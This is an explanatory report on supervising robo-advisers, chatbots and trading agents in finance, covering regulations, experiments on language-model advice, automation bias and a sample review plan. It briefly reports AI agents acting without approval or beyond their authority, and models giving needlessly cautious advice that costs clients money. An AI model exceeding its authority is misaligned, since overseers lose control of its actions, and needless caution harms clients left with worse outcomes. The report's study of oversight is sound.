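| Rule | Would it cover her robo-adviser? | What could expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| RG 255 | Yes, in Australia | Tests after the form changed, if the firm counts that as a change to the algorithm |
| FINRA's supervision rule | Only if the firm is an American broker | Whatever tests the firm wrote into its own procedures |
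| EU suitability rules | Yes, in the EU | Testing and review of the advice |
| GDPR Article 22 | Uncertain | Her own request for a person to look again |
| AI Act Article 14 | Probably not | Nothing, since the duty would not apply |

No published study seems to compare clients' losses before and after one of these rules took effect. Simply comparing countries would not settle whether the rules make advice safer, because regulators also differ in how hard they look for faults. A country with strict rules and frequent inspections could report more failures than one where nobody checks.

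### Regulators' own doubts

Some regulators now question how much a human in the loop can do. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point about AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on their own, such as buying goods or trading. She told the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra that relying on a person to approve everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

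If an agent made 10,000 trades a day and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the firm would need about 21 reviewers, each working eight hours without a break. They would also have to keep paying attention even though nearly all the trades were routine.

Breeden said that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed. The Bank is also considering market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crisis. A person or an automatic trigger would still have to detect the fault. A market crash is easy to notice, but the losses of Betterment's trust-account clients went unnoticed, so a kill switch would not have helped them.

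The UK's Senior Managers regime makes managers personally accountable, which gives them a reason to take oversight seriously, but they still need tests and records to find faults. A manager who learns about a model only from summary reports may be no more aware of its errors than her clients are.

The FCA still supports human oversight. In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, listed it alongside risk-based controls and senior managers' personal responsibility, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). She added that firms should set up governance before deployment.

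People also still make most of the decisions at firms that use agents. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published that month, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans made and carried out. The sample does not represent the whole sector.

The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If firms report near-misses honestly, regulators could start to learn how often supervisors catch a fault before it hurts clients, which enforcement cases almost never reveal. The reports will still leave out any faults that firms haven't noticed.

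## Is a chatbot harder to supervise than a fixed advice algorithm?

A chatbot is harder to test than a fixed algorithm, but it can leave a fuller record of what it told each client. A fixed algorithm gives the same answer to the same inputs, so a supervisor can list its rules and check them. Most current chatbots run on language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data. Their answers can vary with the client's wording, the version of the model and chance. As Mills notes, a firm may need to show why it treated one customer differently from another, which is hard if nobody can reconstruct the basis for an answer.

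### The same client put to each

Suppose the house-buyer's robo-adviser uses a form with six questions, each with five possible answers, so there are 5^6, or 15,625, ways to fill it in. A short program can try all of them and list every case in which a client who needs her money within five years gets more than 40% in shares. If the list is empty, the rules cannot produce that result until somebody changes them. The test has to begin with the form, because testing only the scoring code would miss the confusion between months and years.

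Her firm then replaces the form with a chatbot. If she first writes that she is saving for a house, the chatbot may suggest mostly cash and bonds. If she first writes that she is 32 and wants her $50,000 to grow, it may recommend 80% in shares and may not change that advice when she mentions the house six messages later.

A tester cannot list everything a client might write to a chatbot. The tester could try 100 versions of one client's story, but the same version can produce a different answer the next time. If one version leads to bad advice 2% of the time, the tester needs about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad answer. Testing all 100 versions this way would take about 15,000 runs, nearly as many as were needed to test the fixed algorithm on every possible client. Somebody also has to read and judge each answer, and the testing has to be repeated when the model changes.

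| What a reviewer checks | Fixed algorithm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The client's facts | Whether the program used what she entered on the form | Everything she wrote, and anything the chatbot should have asked |
| The recommendation | Whether it follows the firm's rule | Whether it suits her, since there may be no written rule |
| The explanation | Standard text, approved once | Every figure, tax rule and claim about a product |
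| A repeat of the test | After a change to the form, code or settings | After a change to the model, its instructions or the documents it uses |

Fluent prose can also hide a mistake. In 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked several chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings or investment account. The real limit was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot answered without correcting the figure. A form could have rejected any amount above the limit. A reviewer reading the chatbot's answer has to know the limit and think to check it, and automation bias makes the reviewer less likely to check.

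A firm can make a chatbot more predictable by keeping to one version of the model and lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary by chance, but the answers would still depend on the client's wording. The firm could also have the chatbot collect the facts and fixed rules choose the portfolio. The supervisor can then test the rules as before and check separately whether the chatbot recorded the facts correctly. This could work better than a form, because a client may mention a sick parent or a house purchase that no question covered.

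### How good is the advice?

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared language models with 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe. In late 2019 and early 2020, the advisers read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and recommended one of seven portfolios to each, from the safest (1) to the riskiest (7). The researchers later gave the same cases to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2 Flash-Lite.

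The researchers used two prompts. The "biased" prompt began with a real adviser's profile, including age, gender and personal investments, but told the model to disregard any bias from that background. The "unbiased" prompt left the profile out. They ran each prompt once for every pairing of an adviser and a case, which gave roughly 1,900 answers per model and prompt.

The advisers chose 3.68 on average. With the unbiased prompt, ChatGPT averaged about 3.5 and Gemini about 2.5. The models' recommendations also varied less from client to client than the advisers' did.

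The advisers were also biased, in that those who held more shares tended to have real clients who held more. A difference of 31 percentage points in an adviser's own portfolio corresponded to about five points in her clients' portfolios. Gemini's recommendations also reflected the adviser's own investments when the prompt included them, despite the instruction to disregard them, but ChatGPT's did not. Removing the adviser's profile from the prompt ended this effect in Gemini but made its advice even more cautious, while it brought ChatGPT's advice closer to the advisers'.

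An instruction in a prompt is therefore not a reliable control. A correction that helps with one model can make another worse, so a firm that switches models has to repeat its tests.

Too much caution costs a client money if she could have taken more risk. Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimate that for every 100,000 invested, a client who followed Gemini's unbiased advice would have about 49,000 less after 20 years than one who followed the advisers. With ChatGPT the shortfall would be 7,900. These sums seem inconsistent with the paper's abstract, which puts the loss at roughly 1% to 7% of final wealth. At 5% annual growth, 100,000 would become about 265,000, and 49,000 is 18% of that. The evidence that the models were more cautious is much stronger than the estimate of what their caution costs.

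The advisers' average may not be the right answer either, since their own holdings influenced the advisers. Newer models have replaced both of those in the study and may behave differently.

Other experiments found different faults. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to build portfolios for 64 investor profiles. The advice was generally suitable, and they found no evidence of gender discrimination, but some models seemed to favour investments from the client's home country. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, found that language models' portfolios carried extra risks, including too much money in particular countries and industries, in recent winners and in high-fee funds. Changing the prompt only partly fixed these problems.

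These results are compatible because a model can be too cautious about how much to put in shares and still choose a badly diversified set of shares. A supervisor would need separate tests for the two problems, and reading files one at a time might reveal neither. Portfolio 3 looks prudent for almost any client, and only a comparison across many clients would show that the model gives it to people who could take on the risk of portfolio 5.

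### Agents leave less time for review

In the United States, the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own AI agents and have them trade under set criteria, according to Mills.

If a chatbot only gives advice, the client has time to reconsider or ask someone else before she acts, but an agent that trades for her may act within seconds. If it wrongly sells a fund on which the house-buyer has gained $8,000, she owes $1,200 in tax at a rate of 15%. A supervisor who notices an hour later can buy the fund back, which will reduce the house-buyer's tax when she eventually sells, but she still owes the $1,200.

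Mistakes also add up until someone catches them. If a firm's agents make 600 transfers an hour and get 1% of them wrong, a supervisor who stops them after ten minutes has one bad transfer to correct. If the supervisor finds out the next morning, after 16 hours, there are 96.

Mills expects firms to automate routine actions that are easy to reverse and to keep stronger controls on those that are large or matter more to the customer. This requires someone to classify the actions correctly. Moving savings between two accounts looks easy to reverse, but it isn't if the first account paid a rate the bank no longer offers.

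An agent also changes how clients give consent. Payment rules are based on a person approving each transaction, but a client may authorise an agent weeks before it acts. Mills wants the client's permission recorded in a form that firms can verify, with limits on what the agent may do and a way for the client to cancel it. A supervisor could then check whether an action was within those limits, but the record would not show whether it was wise. An agent allowed to put up to 80% of a house deposit in shares could stay within that limit and still lose so much that the client can't buy the house.

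Mills starts from existing law, under which nobody can sue an AI agent because it has no legal personality, and the regulated firm that uses it remains responsible. Mills thinks the UK's Senior Managers regime works well when people make the decisions and AI only assists or recommends. Once people only monitor the results, the manager remains accountable but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

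Responsibility may also depend on who provides the agent. Mills suggests that if the agent is part of a bank's app, the bank might be liable. If the customer brings her own, she might be responsible for where it sends her money, and the financial firm only for carrying out the transaction. So if the house-buyer's own agent put her deposit in a risky fund, the fund company might have done nothing wrong. Mills expects firms that cannot tell who would bear such a loss to make customers confirm every step. This would restore a human check but remove much of the reason for having an agent.

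### What regulators have said

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to these tools. FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 included a section on generative AI but created no new legal duties. FINRA suggested that brokerage firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check outputs for errors and bias. It also warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond their authority, and that their many steps can make a result hard to trace. It suggested that firms track what agents do, restrict their behaviour and decide where a person should be involved.

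The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2026 included checking whether firms describe their AI accurately and have adequate procedures for supervising it. As with robo-advisers, a written procedure will offer little reassurance unless examiners also look at the test results.

In its response to the Mills Review, the UK's FCA called its reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime "critical" to keeping pace with AI. Mills would keep both but wants the FCA to clarify how they apply to more autonomous systems, including what counts as reasonable steps for a senior manager. A&O Shearman expects the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later this year (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026).

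International bodies are at an earlier stage. Mills notes that IOSCO, which brings together securities regulators, has published a toolkit for supervising AI, and that the Financial Stability Board has consulted on sound practices. Neither is yet trying to set comprehensive standards.

### Software can check every conversation

A chatbot gives supervisors better records than most human advisers do. An hour's meeting may leave half a page of notes, and a questionnaire records only the answers to its own questions. A chatbot's log can include every word the client and the chatbot wrote. If 300,000 clients each had one 1,500-word conversation a year, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 20 full-time reviewers. A program could screen them all and pass the suspicious ones to a person.

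Even a fairly crude program might be useful. Using invented rates, suppose that 1% of the conversations, or 3,000, contain bad advice, and that the program catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 8,340 conversations, 2,400 of them correctly, and miss 600 that contain bad advice. At 15 minutes each, reviewers would need about 2,100 hours to read the flagged conversations. If they used the same time to read a random sample, they would find only about 83 cases of bad advice.

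A program can easily check whether the chatbot gave the correct ISA limit or recorded when the client needs her money. Judging whether an explanation misled her is harder, and a firm would probably use another language model for that.

The evidence that a language model can check a chatbot's answers comes mostly from outside finance. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two chatbot answers. It agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But in a small test on maths questions, it misjudged 14 of 20 cases. When the researchers gave it a correct answer for comparison, it misjudged three.

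Current models are much better at maths than GPT-4 was in 2023, but the result still suggests that a checker needs a reliable answer to compare against. If a firm uses the same model to write advice and to check it, it may get the same tax limit wrong both times. People's preferences are a poor measure of suitability, since a reader can prefer a clear answer that is wrong.

Mills expects firms to rely less on manual samples and more on continuous monitoring. Some firms that use AI for customer support and fraud detection told him they were already moving that way, but he gives no figures on how many errors they catch. There seems to be no published trial of automated checking on real conversations about financial advice.

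A log also helps once someone has found a mistake. If one client complains that the chatbot gave her the wrong ISA limit, the firm can search every conversation for the same error and contact the other clients affected, which Betterment did not do.

### When nobody has the job of checking

If a consumer asks a general chatbot such as ChatGPT about her savings, no adviser or compliance officer is responsible for checking the answer for mistakes. The company that runs the chatbot may keep a record of the conversation, but it generally has no duty to give her suitable financial advice.

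UK regulation covers specified activities, such as making personal investment recommendations as a business. Mills is concerned that a general chatbot can influence the same decision without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. Regulated firms complain that this is unfair competition. Under a recent scheme called targeted support, these firms can make recommendations to groups of similar consumers, while a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person.

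Mills recommends that the FCA consider reviewing the use of general chatbots within three to six months of his July report. The review would cover the harm they might do and whether the FCA should change its guidance or ask the government to change the law. He also suggests that the FCA explore a free, public-interest AI service for financial information and guidance, which would at least have an organisation responsible for its quality.

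In the Mills survey, only 26% of consumers agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI in financial services, 57% agreed. Users of AI were far more likely to trust it to explain things clearly (75%) than to avoid misleading information (23%). However, Mills classes 7% of consumers as over-reliant, meaning that they have little confidence in their ability to use AI but tend to trust what it produces.

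Debt advisers and consumer groups told Mills about clients who had first consulted a general chatbot and got incorrect answers. The advisers then had to guide them back to a safer course, which can be difficult because false information may keep influencing people even after it is corrected. Those clients had reached an adviser who could recognise the mistake, but if the house-buyer asks a chatbot at home and puts her deposit in shares, she may never show the answer to anyone.

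## Which changes help supervisors catch more errors?

A supervisor who spots errors easily is little use if she can't act on them, and one with full authority is little use if she never sees them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for effective oversight:

- Causal power is the ability to change what the system does, or what follows from it. An adviser who can reject the house-buyer's portfolio has some. If the software sends the same portfolio back the next morning, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
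- Epistemic access is knowing enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. The adviser needs to see that the scoring rule used 60 years, but she doesn't need to read the code.
- Self-control is the ability to choose an action and follow through with it. On her 38th file of the day, an adviser may know that she should look up the purchase date and still fail to do it because her attention has gone.
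- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. An adviser whose bonus depends on how many files she closes has a reason to want something else.

Barr Rosenberg had plenty of knowledge and power when he told his staff to keep quiet about an error, but he lacked fitting intentions.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the risk. By that test, the adviser who never saw the 60 years is not responsible for the mistake, even though she signed the plan. The paper defines effective oversight but does not measure how much each condition matters. It also treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a firm still has to decide how effective its oversight needs to be.

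### What the employer has to provide

An adviser can't give herself more time or authority. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, a regulator, applied the four conditions to organisations. It asks organisations to give reviewers enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures, and let them override the system without fear of the consequences.

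Formal authority to change an algorithm's result is not enough, as the case of Poland's employment service shows. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, and advisers could change the category. According to the EDPS, advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited them.

The EDPS also warns against keeping a person in place to take the blame. After a failure, it wants organisations to examine the alerts, procedures and screens before asking why the reviewer didn't stop it. In the house-buyer's case, investigators would first look at why the time horizon was on a different screen. This should make staff more willing to report mistakes, although the EDPS cites no trial in which an organisation adopted these measures and then caught more errors.

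Supervisors may also gain more from choosing better which files to check than from having more time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline cases, or answers where they thought the AI was likely to be too generous. The study was small and looked at how participants experienced the work, so it can't show which approach finds more errors.

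### How well has anyone tested the remedies?

| Change | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement before seeing the model's | Experiments in other fields, with mixed results | Time on every file |
| Planting known errors | Used in other fields, mainly to measure detection | Preparing the errors and keeping them away from clients |
| Changing the explanation on the screen | Experiments in finance, with consumers and loan evaluators | Design and testing |
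| Logging and auditing agreements as well as overrides | Argument | Time to write and read reasons |
| Independent testing | Argument, and losses at firms without it | Skilled staff |
| Approving every change to a live model | Argument, and losses at firms without it | Slower changes |
| Authority to suspend advice without penalty | Argument | Unnecessary pauses |

None of these experiments tested supervisors at a robo-adviser. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of human oversight as part of the approval of high-risk systems. A large advice firm could run its own modest trial by giving half its reviewers a new screen, planting the same errors in everyone's files, and counting how many each group caught.

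### Judging before seeing the model's answer

An adviser who has already written "mostly cash, she needs the money in five years" will probably notice when the model recommends 80% in shares. If the adviser sees the model's answer first, she may look for reasons why it is right.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 American online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing.

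When the AI was wrong, workers who faced an obstacle identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for those without AI. The obstacles therefore prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that having workers judge first works better than having them wait briefly.

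Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with an obstacle (57%) as without one (56%). If the obstacles helped when the AI was wrong, they presumably did some harm when it was right. By a rough calculation, accuracy on those meals was 67% with an obstacle and 72% without. The gap could be chance, but if it is real, obstacles would do more harm than good with an accurate model. In every 100 files, if the model is wrong on five, an obstacle would lead to about one more correct decision on those five and nearly five fewer on the rest.

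Results from professional settings are no more encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) adds that compulsory checks can become a formality or make a person more committed to a mistaken first view. The bankers at the German savings bank recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the rating first, so it can't show whether this order helps in finance.

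The time required is easier to estimate. If drafting a view takes ten minutes, an adviser with 40 files a day would need almost seven extra hours. She could instead draft views for four files chosen at random, which would take 40 minutes.

Those four files would also keep her in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies. After clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall. Nuclear regulators in the United States already require reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and to pass an operating test every year.

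### Planting known errors

Airport security software sometimes inserts an image of a fictional weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. A reviewer who encounters one real error in 1,000 files may stop expecting any, and planted errors give her a reason to keep looking. They also let her manager calculate a detection rate, which isn't possible with real errors because nobody knows how many she missed.

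In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos by changing 34 of the 120 scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They later excluded eight of these errors as invalid. Twelve experts rated the videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and recorded how far they agreed with each. Given one planted error and one sound score, the experts' agreement ratings would identify the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the experts did not accept the AI's scores blindly, but they had already formed their own views and had been told to verify the scores instead of copying them. Advisers who see the model's answer first might do worse.

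A firm that tests its reviewers with planted errors has to count false alarms as well as misses, as Gan and Gan propose, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. The tests should also include omissions, such as an account in which tax-loss harvesting has silently stopped.

The reviewers' catch rate measures only part of a firm's protection against errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes counting the planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and people. Suppose a firm plants 100 errors, its software catches 70, and reviewers catch 12 of the other 30. The reviewers catch only 40% of the errors left to them, but only 18 of the original 100 get past both checks. The paper also proposes measuring the time from an action to an alert, from the alert to a review, and from the review to a repair. At AXA Rosenberg, these measurements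 would have shown how long it took to discover the error and how long it then took to fix it.

### What the reviewer sees on the screen

The UK's FCA has tested how explanations affect people's ability to spot bad credit decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Each participant judged five applications, three of which the algorithm had wrongly rejected.

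In one case, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it rejected someone who earned £180,000 purely because of past debt collection. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000. Everyone saw the applicant's profile, but the researchers randomly varied the explanation that came with it.

| Explanation | Challenged the wrong data | Challenged reliance on one fact | Challenged the ignored income | Felt confident about challenging decisions |
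|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the facts it used, and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| The facts it used, with sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Listing all the data made the wrong entry slightly harder to spot, perhaps because people had more to read. But it made them up to 20 percentage points more likely to challenge flawed logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the algorithm followed it, not whether the rule makes sense. People who saw the algorithm's logic were also more confident, although they did worse overall.

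The participants were consumers, not supervisors. A compliance officer who knows the business might question a rule more readily, or might defer to it because her own firm wrote it. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four was better than none. The decisions counted as right came from a simplified model of who would miss a payment.

Still, the results suggest dividing the work between software and the reviewer. Software can compare the data on the client's form with the data the model used, since that takes no judgement. The reviewer can then look at everything the firm knows about the client and, before seeing the rule, decide whether the advice makes sense.

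The screen should also make checking quick. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Showing the time horizon that the model used would make the house-buyer's case that easy to check, but a paragraph about long-term growth would not.

### Recording agreements as well as overrides

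A log of overrides shows which recommendations an adviser rejected, but her worst mistakes may have been to accept others. The EDPS describes an audit which found that police officers followed 95% of the recommendations made by VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Auditors would need to know the officers' reasons to tell how often they had thought about a recommendation before accepting it.

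Lumbroso proposes that every recorded decision state what would have reversed it. This gives an auditor reasoning to check, which a click on "approve" does not. The adviser who approves the house-buyer's portfolio might write: "Suitable because she won't need the money for decades. I would reject it if she needed it within ten years." An auditor who sees on the form that she plans to buy a house in five years can then tell that the approval was wrong.

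No experiment has tested whether requiring a written reason for every decision makes advisers more careful, and they could copy the same sentence into every file. At a minute per file, an adviser who reviews 40 files a day would spend 40 minutes writing reasons. But requiring a reason only when advisers override the model could be worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that people may let a bad output through if rejecting it means filing a report. Requiring as much writing for an approval as for a rejection removes that incentive.

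The firm then has to read the log. Each month, an auditor could randomly select 20 cases where the adviser agreed with the model and 20 where she overrode it, and judge them without knowing what either had decided. If most of the overrides are wrong, the adviser needs better information or fewer chances to intervene. If several of the agreements are wrong, she probably isn't checking the model's advice.

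### Testing, approving changes and stopping the model

An independent tester who starts from the client's answers is less likely to share the developer's mistaken assumptions. The losses from AXA Rosenberg's unchecked code are good evidence that such testing is worth paying for, but one case isn't enough to estimate what share of errors a tester would catch.

Whoever approves changes needs to be able to understand and refuse them, unlike the engineers at Two Sigma who carried out requests without reviewing them. Approval should cover forms, data feeds and settings as well as code. Waiting for approval can hurt clients when the change is an urgent repair, so a firm could let an engineer restore the last approved version immediately and require approval only for anything new.

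For important decisions, the EDPS also recommends a second reviewer. In the cockpit research, however, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. The EDPS describes an arrangement that might do better, in which two people judge separately without knowing each other's answers. If each catches half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch three-quarters. But two reviewers who see the same misleading screen will tend to miss the same errors, and the firm has to pay them both.

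Someone also needs the authority to stop the model. The closest evidence from finance is the trade-credit experiment in which lenders with more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation reduced credit risk. That freedom applied only to single decisions, and nobody seems to have tested the power to suspend a whole service. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, among people overseeing a drone that crashed, those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome. A compliance officer who can only send emails about a faulty model may similarly stop feeling responsible for it, though the study did not measure whether people with a choice noticed more faults.

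Australia's RG 255 calls for firms to suspend faulty advice, but it can't protect the career of an employee who orders a suspension that proves unnecessary, so the employer has to.

### A review plan for tax-loss harvesting

The plan below combines several of these remedies for a hypothetical robo-adviser that harvests tax losses in 300,000 accounts. The thresholds are examples, and a firm would set its own from its records.

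| What to check | Who checks it | How often | What stops the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live code and settings against the approved version | Model validator | Every morning before trading | Any difference that nobody approved |
| Sales at a loss against purchases of the same fund up to 30 days before or after, across all the client's accounts at the firm | Compliance analyst | Every evening | More than 20 accounts with wash sales that the model caused |
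| Clients' original choices against the record of scans and trades | Operations analyst | Every evening | Any harvesting trade for a client who had not switched the service on |
| Test accounts of every type, with known right answers | Validator and a tax specialist | Before every change to code, settings, forms or data | A wrong answer blocks the change |
| Sixty files, with at least one from every account type | An adviser, who works out the right trades before seeing the model's | Every quarter | A harmful trade that the model could repeat in other accounts |
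| Planted faults, including missing harvests, in copies of files | Compliance manager | Every month | Nothing, but if reviewers catch under 80%, the firm redesigns their check |
| Marketing claims against what the software does | Compliance officer and an engineer | Every quarter and after every change | Nothing, but the firm withdraws a false claim that day |

Most of this work is reconciliation, which software can do overnight. At an hour each, the adviser's 60 files would take about 60 hours a quarter.

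If a scan misses 150 accounts, the operations analyst should keep the service running, because suspending it would deprive the other 299,850 clients of their harvests too. The analyst should have the fault repaired, check every account for the same cause, and calculate what the 150 clients lost. Wrong trades are a stronger reason to suspend the service, because each further day of trading can do harm that the firm can't fully reverse.

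Anyone named in the table can stop the service, but only a senior manager can restart it, after the validator has confirmed the repair. The plan makes stopping easy because a short pause costs clients little. Betterment's alternate-day scanning skipped about 410 scans per account and cost its clients about $1.9 million, or less than $5,000 per missed day across all clients. A pause would cost more at a larger firm. A long pause would also cost more, because more of the harvestable losses would disappear before scanning resumed.

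Suppose the compliance analyst sees an odd pattern one evening. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a fault will cause wash sales in 2,000 accounts the next day, at a cost of $100 each. The expected cost of waiting is $20,000, several times the cost of a day's pause, so she should pause the service. In nine out of ten such cases, she will find nothing wrong. If her manager counts those pauses against her, she will learn to wait until she is sure.

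The plan would still miss a harmful design, such as a list of replacement funds chosen because they earn the firm more than cheaper alternatives. A board member whose pay does not depend on the service should therefore ask once a year why each fund is on the list and how much the firm makes from it.
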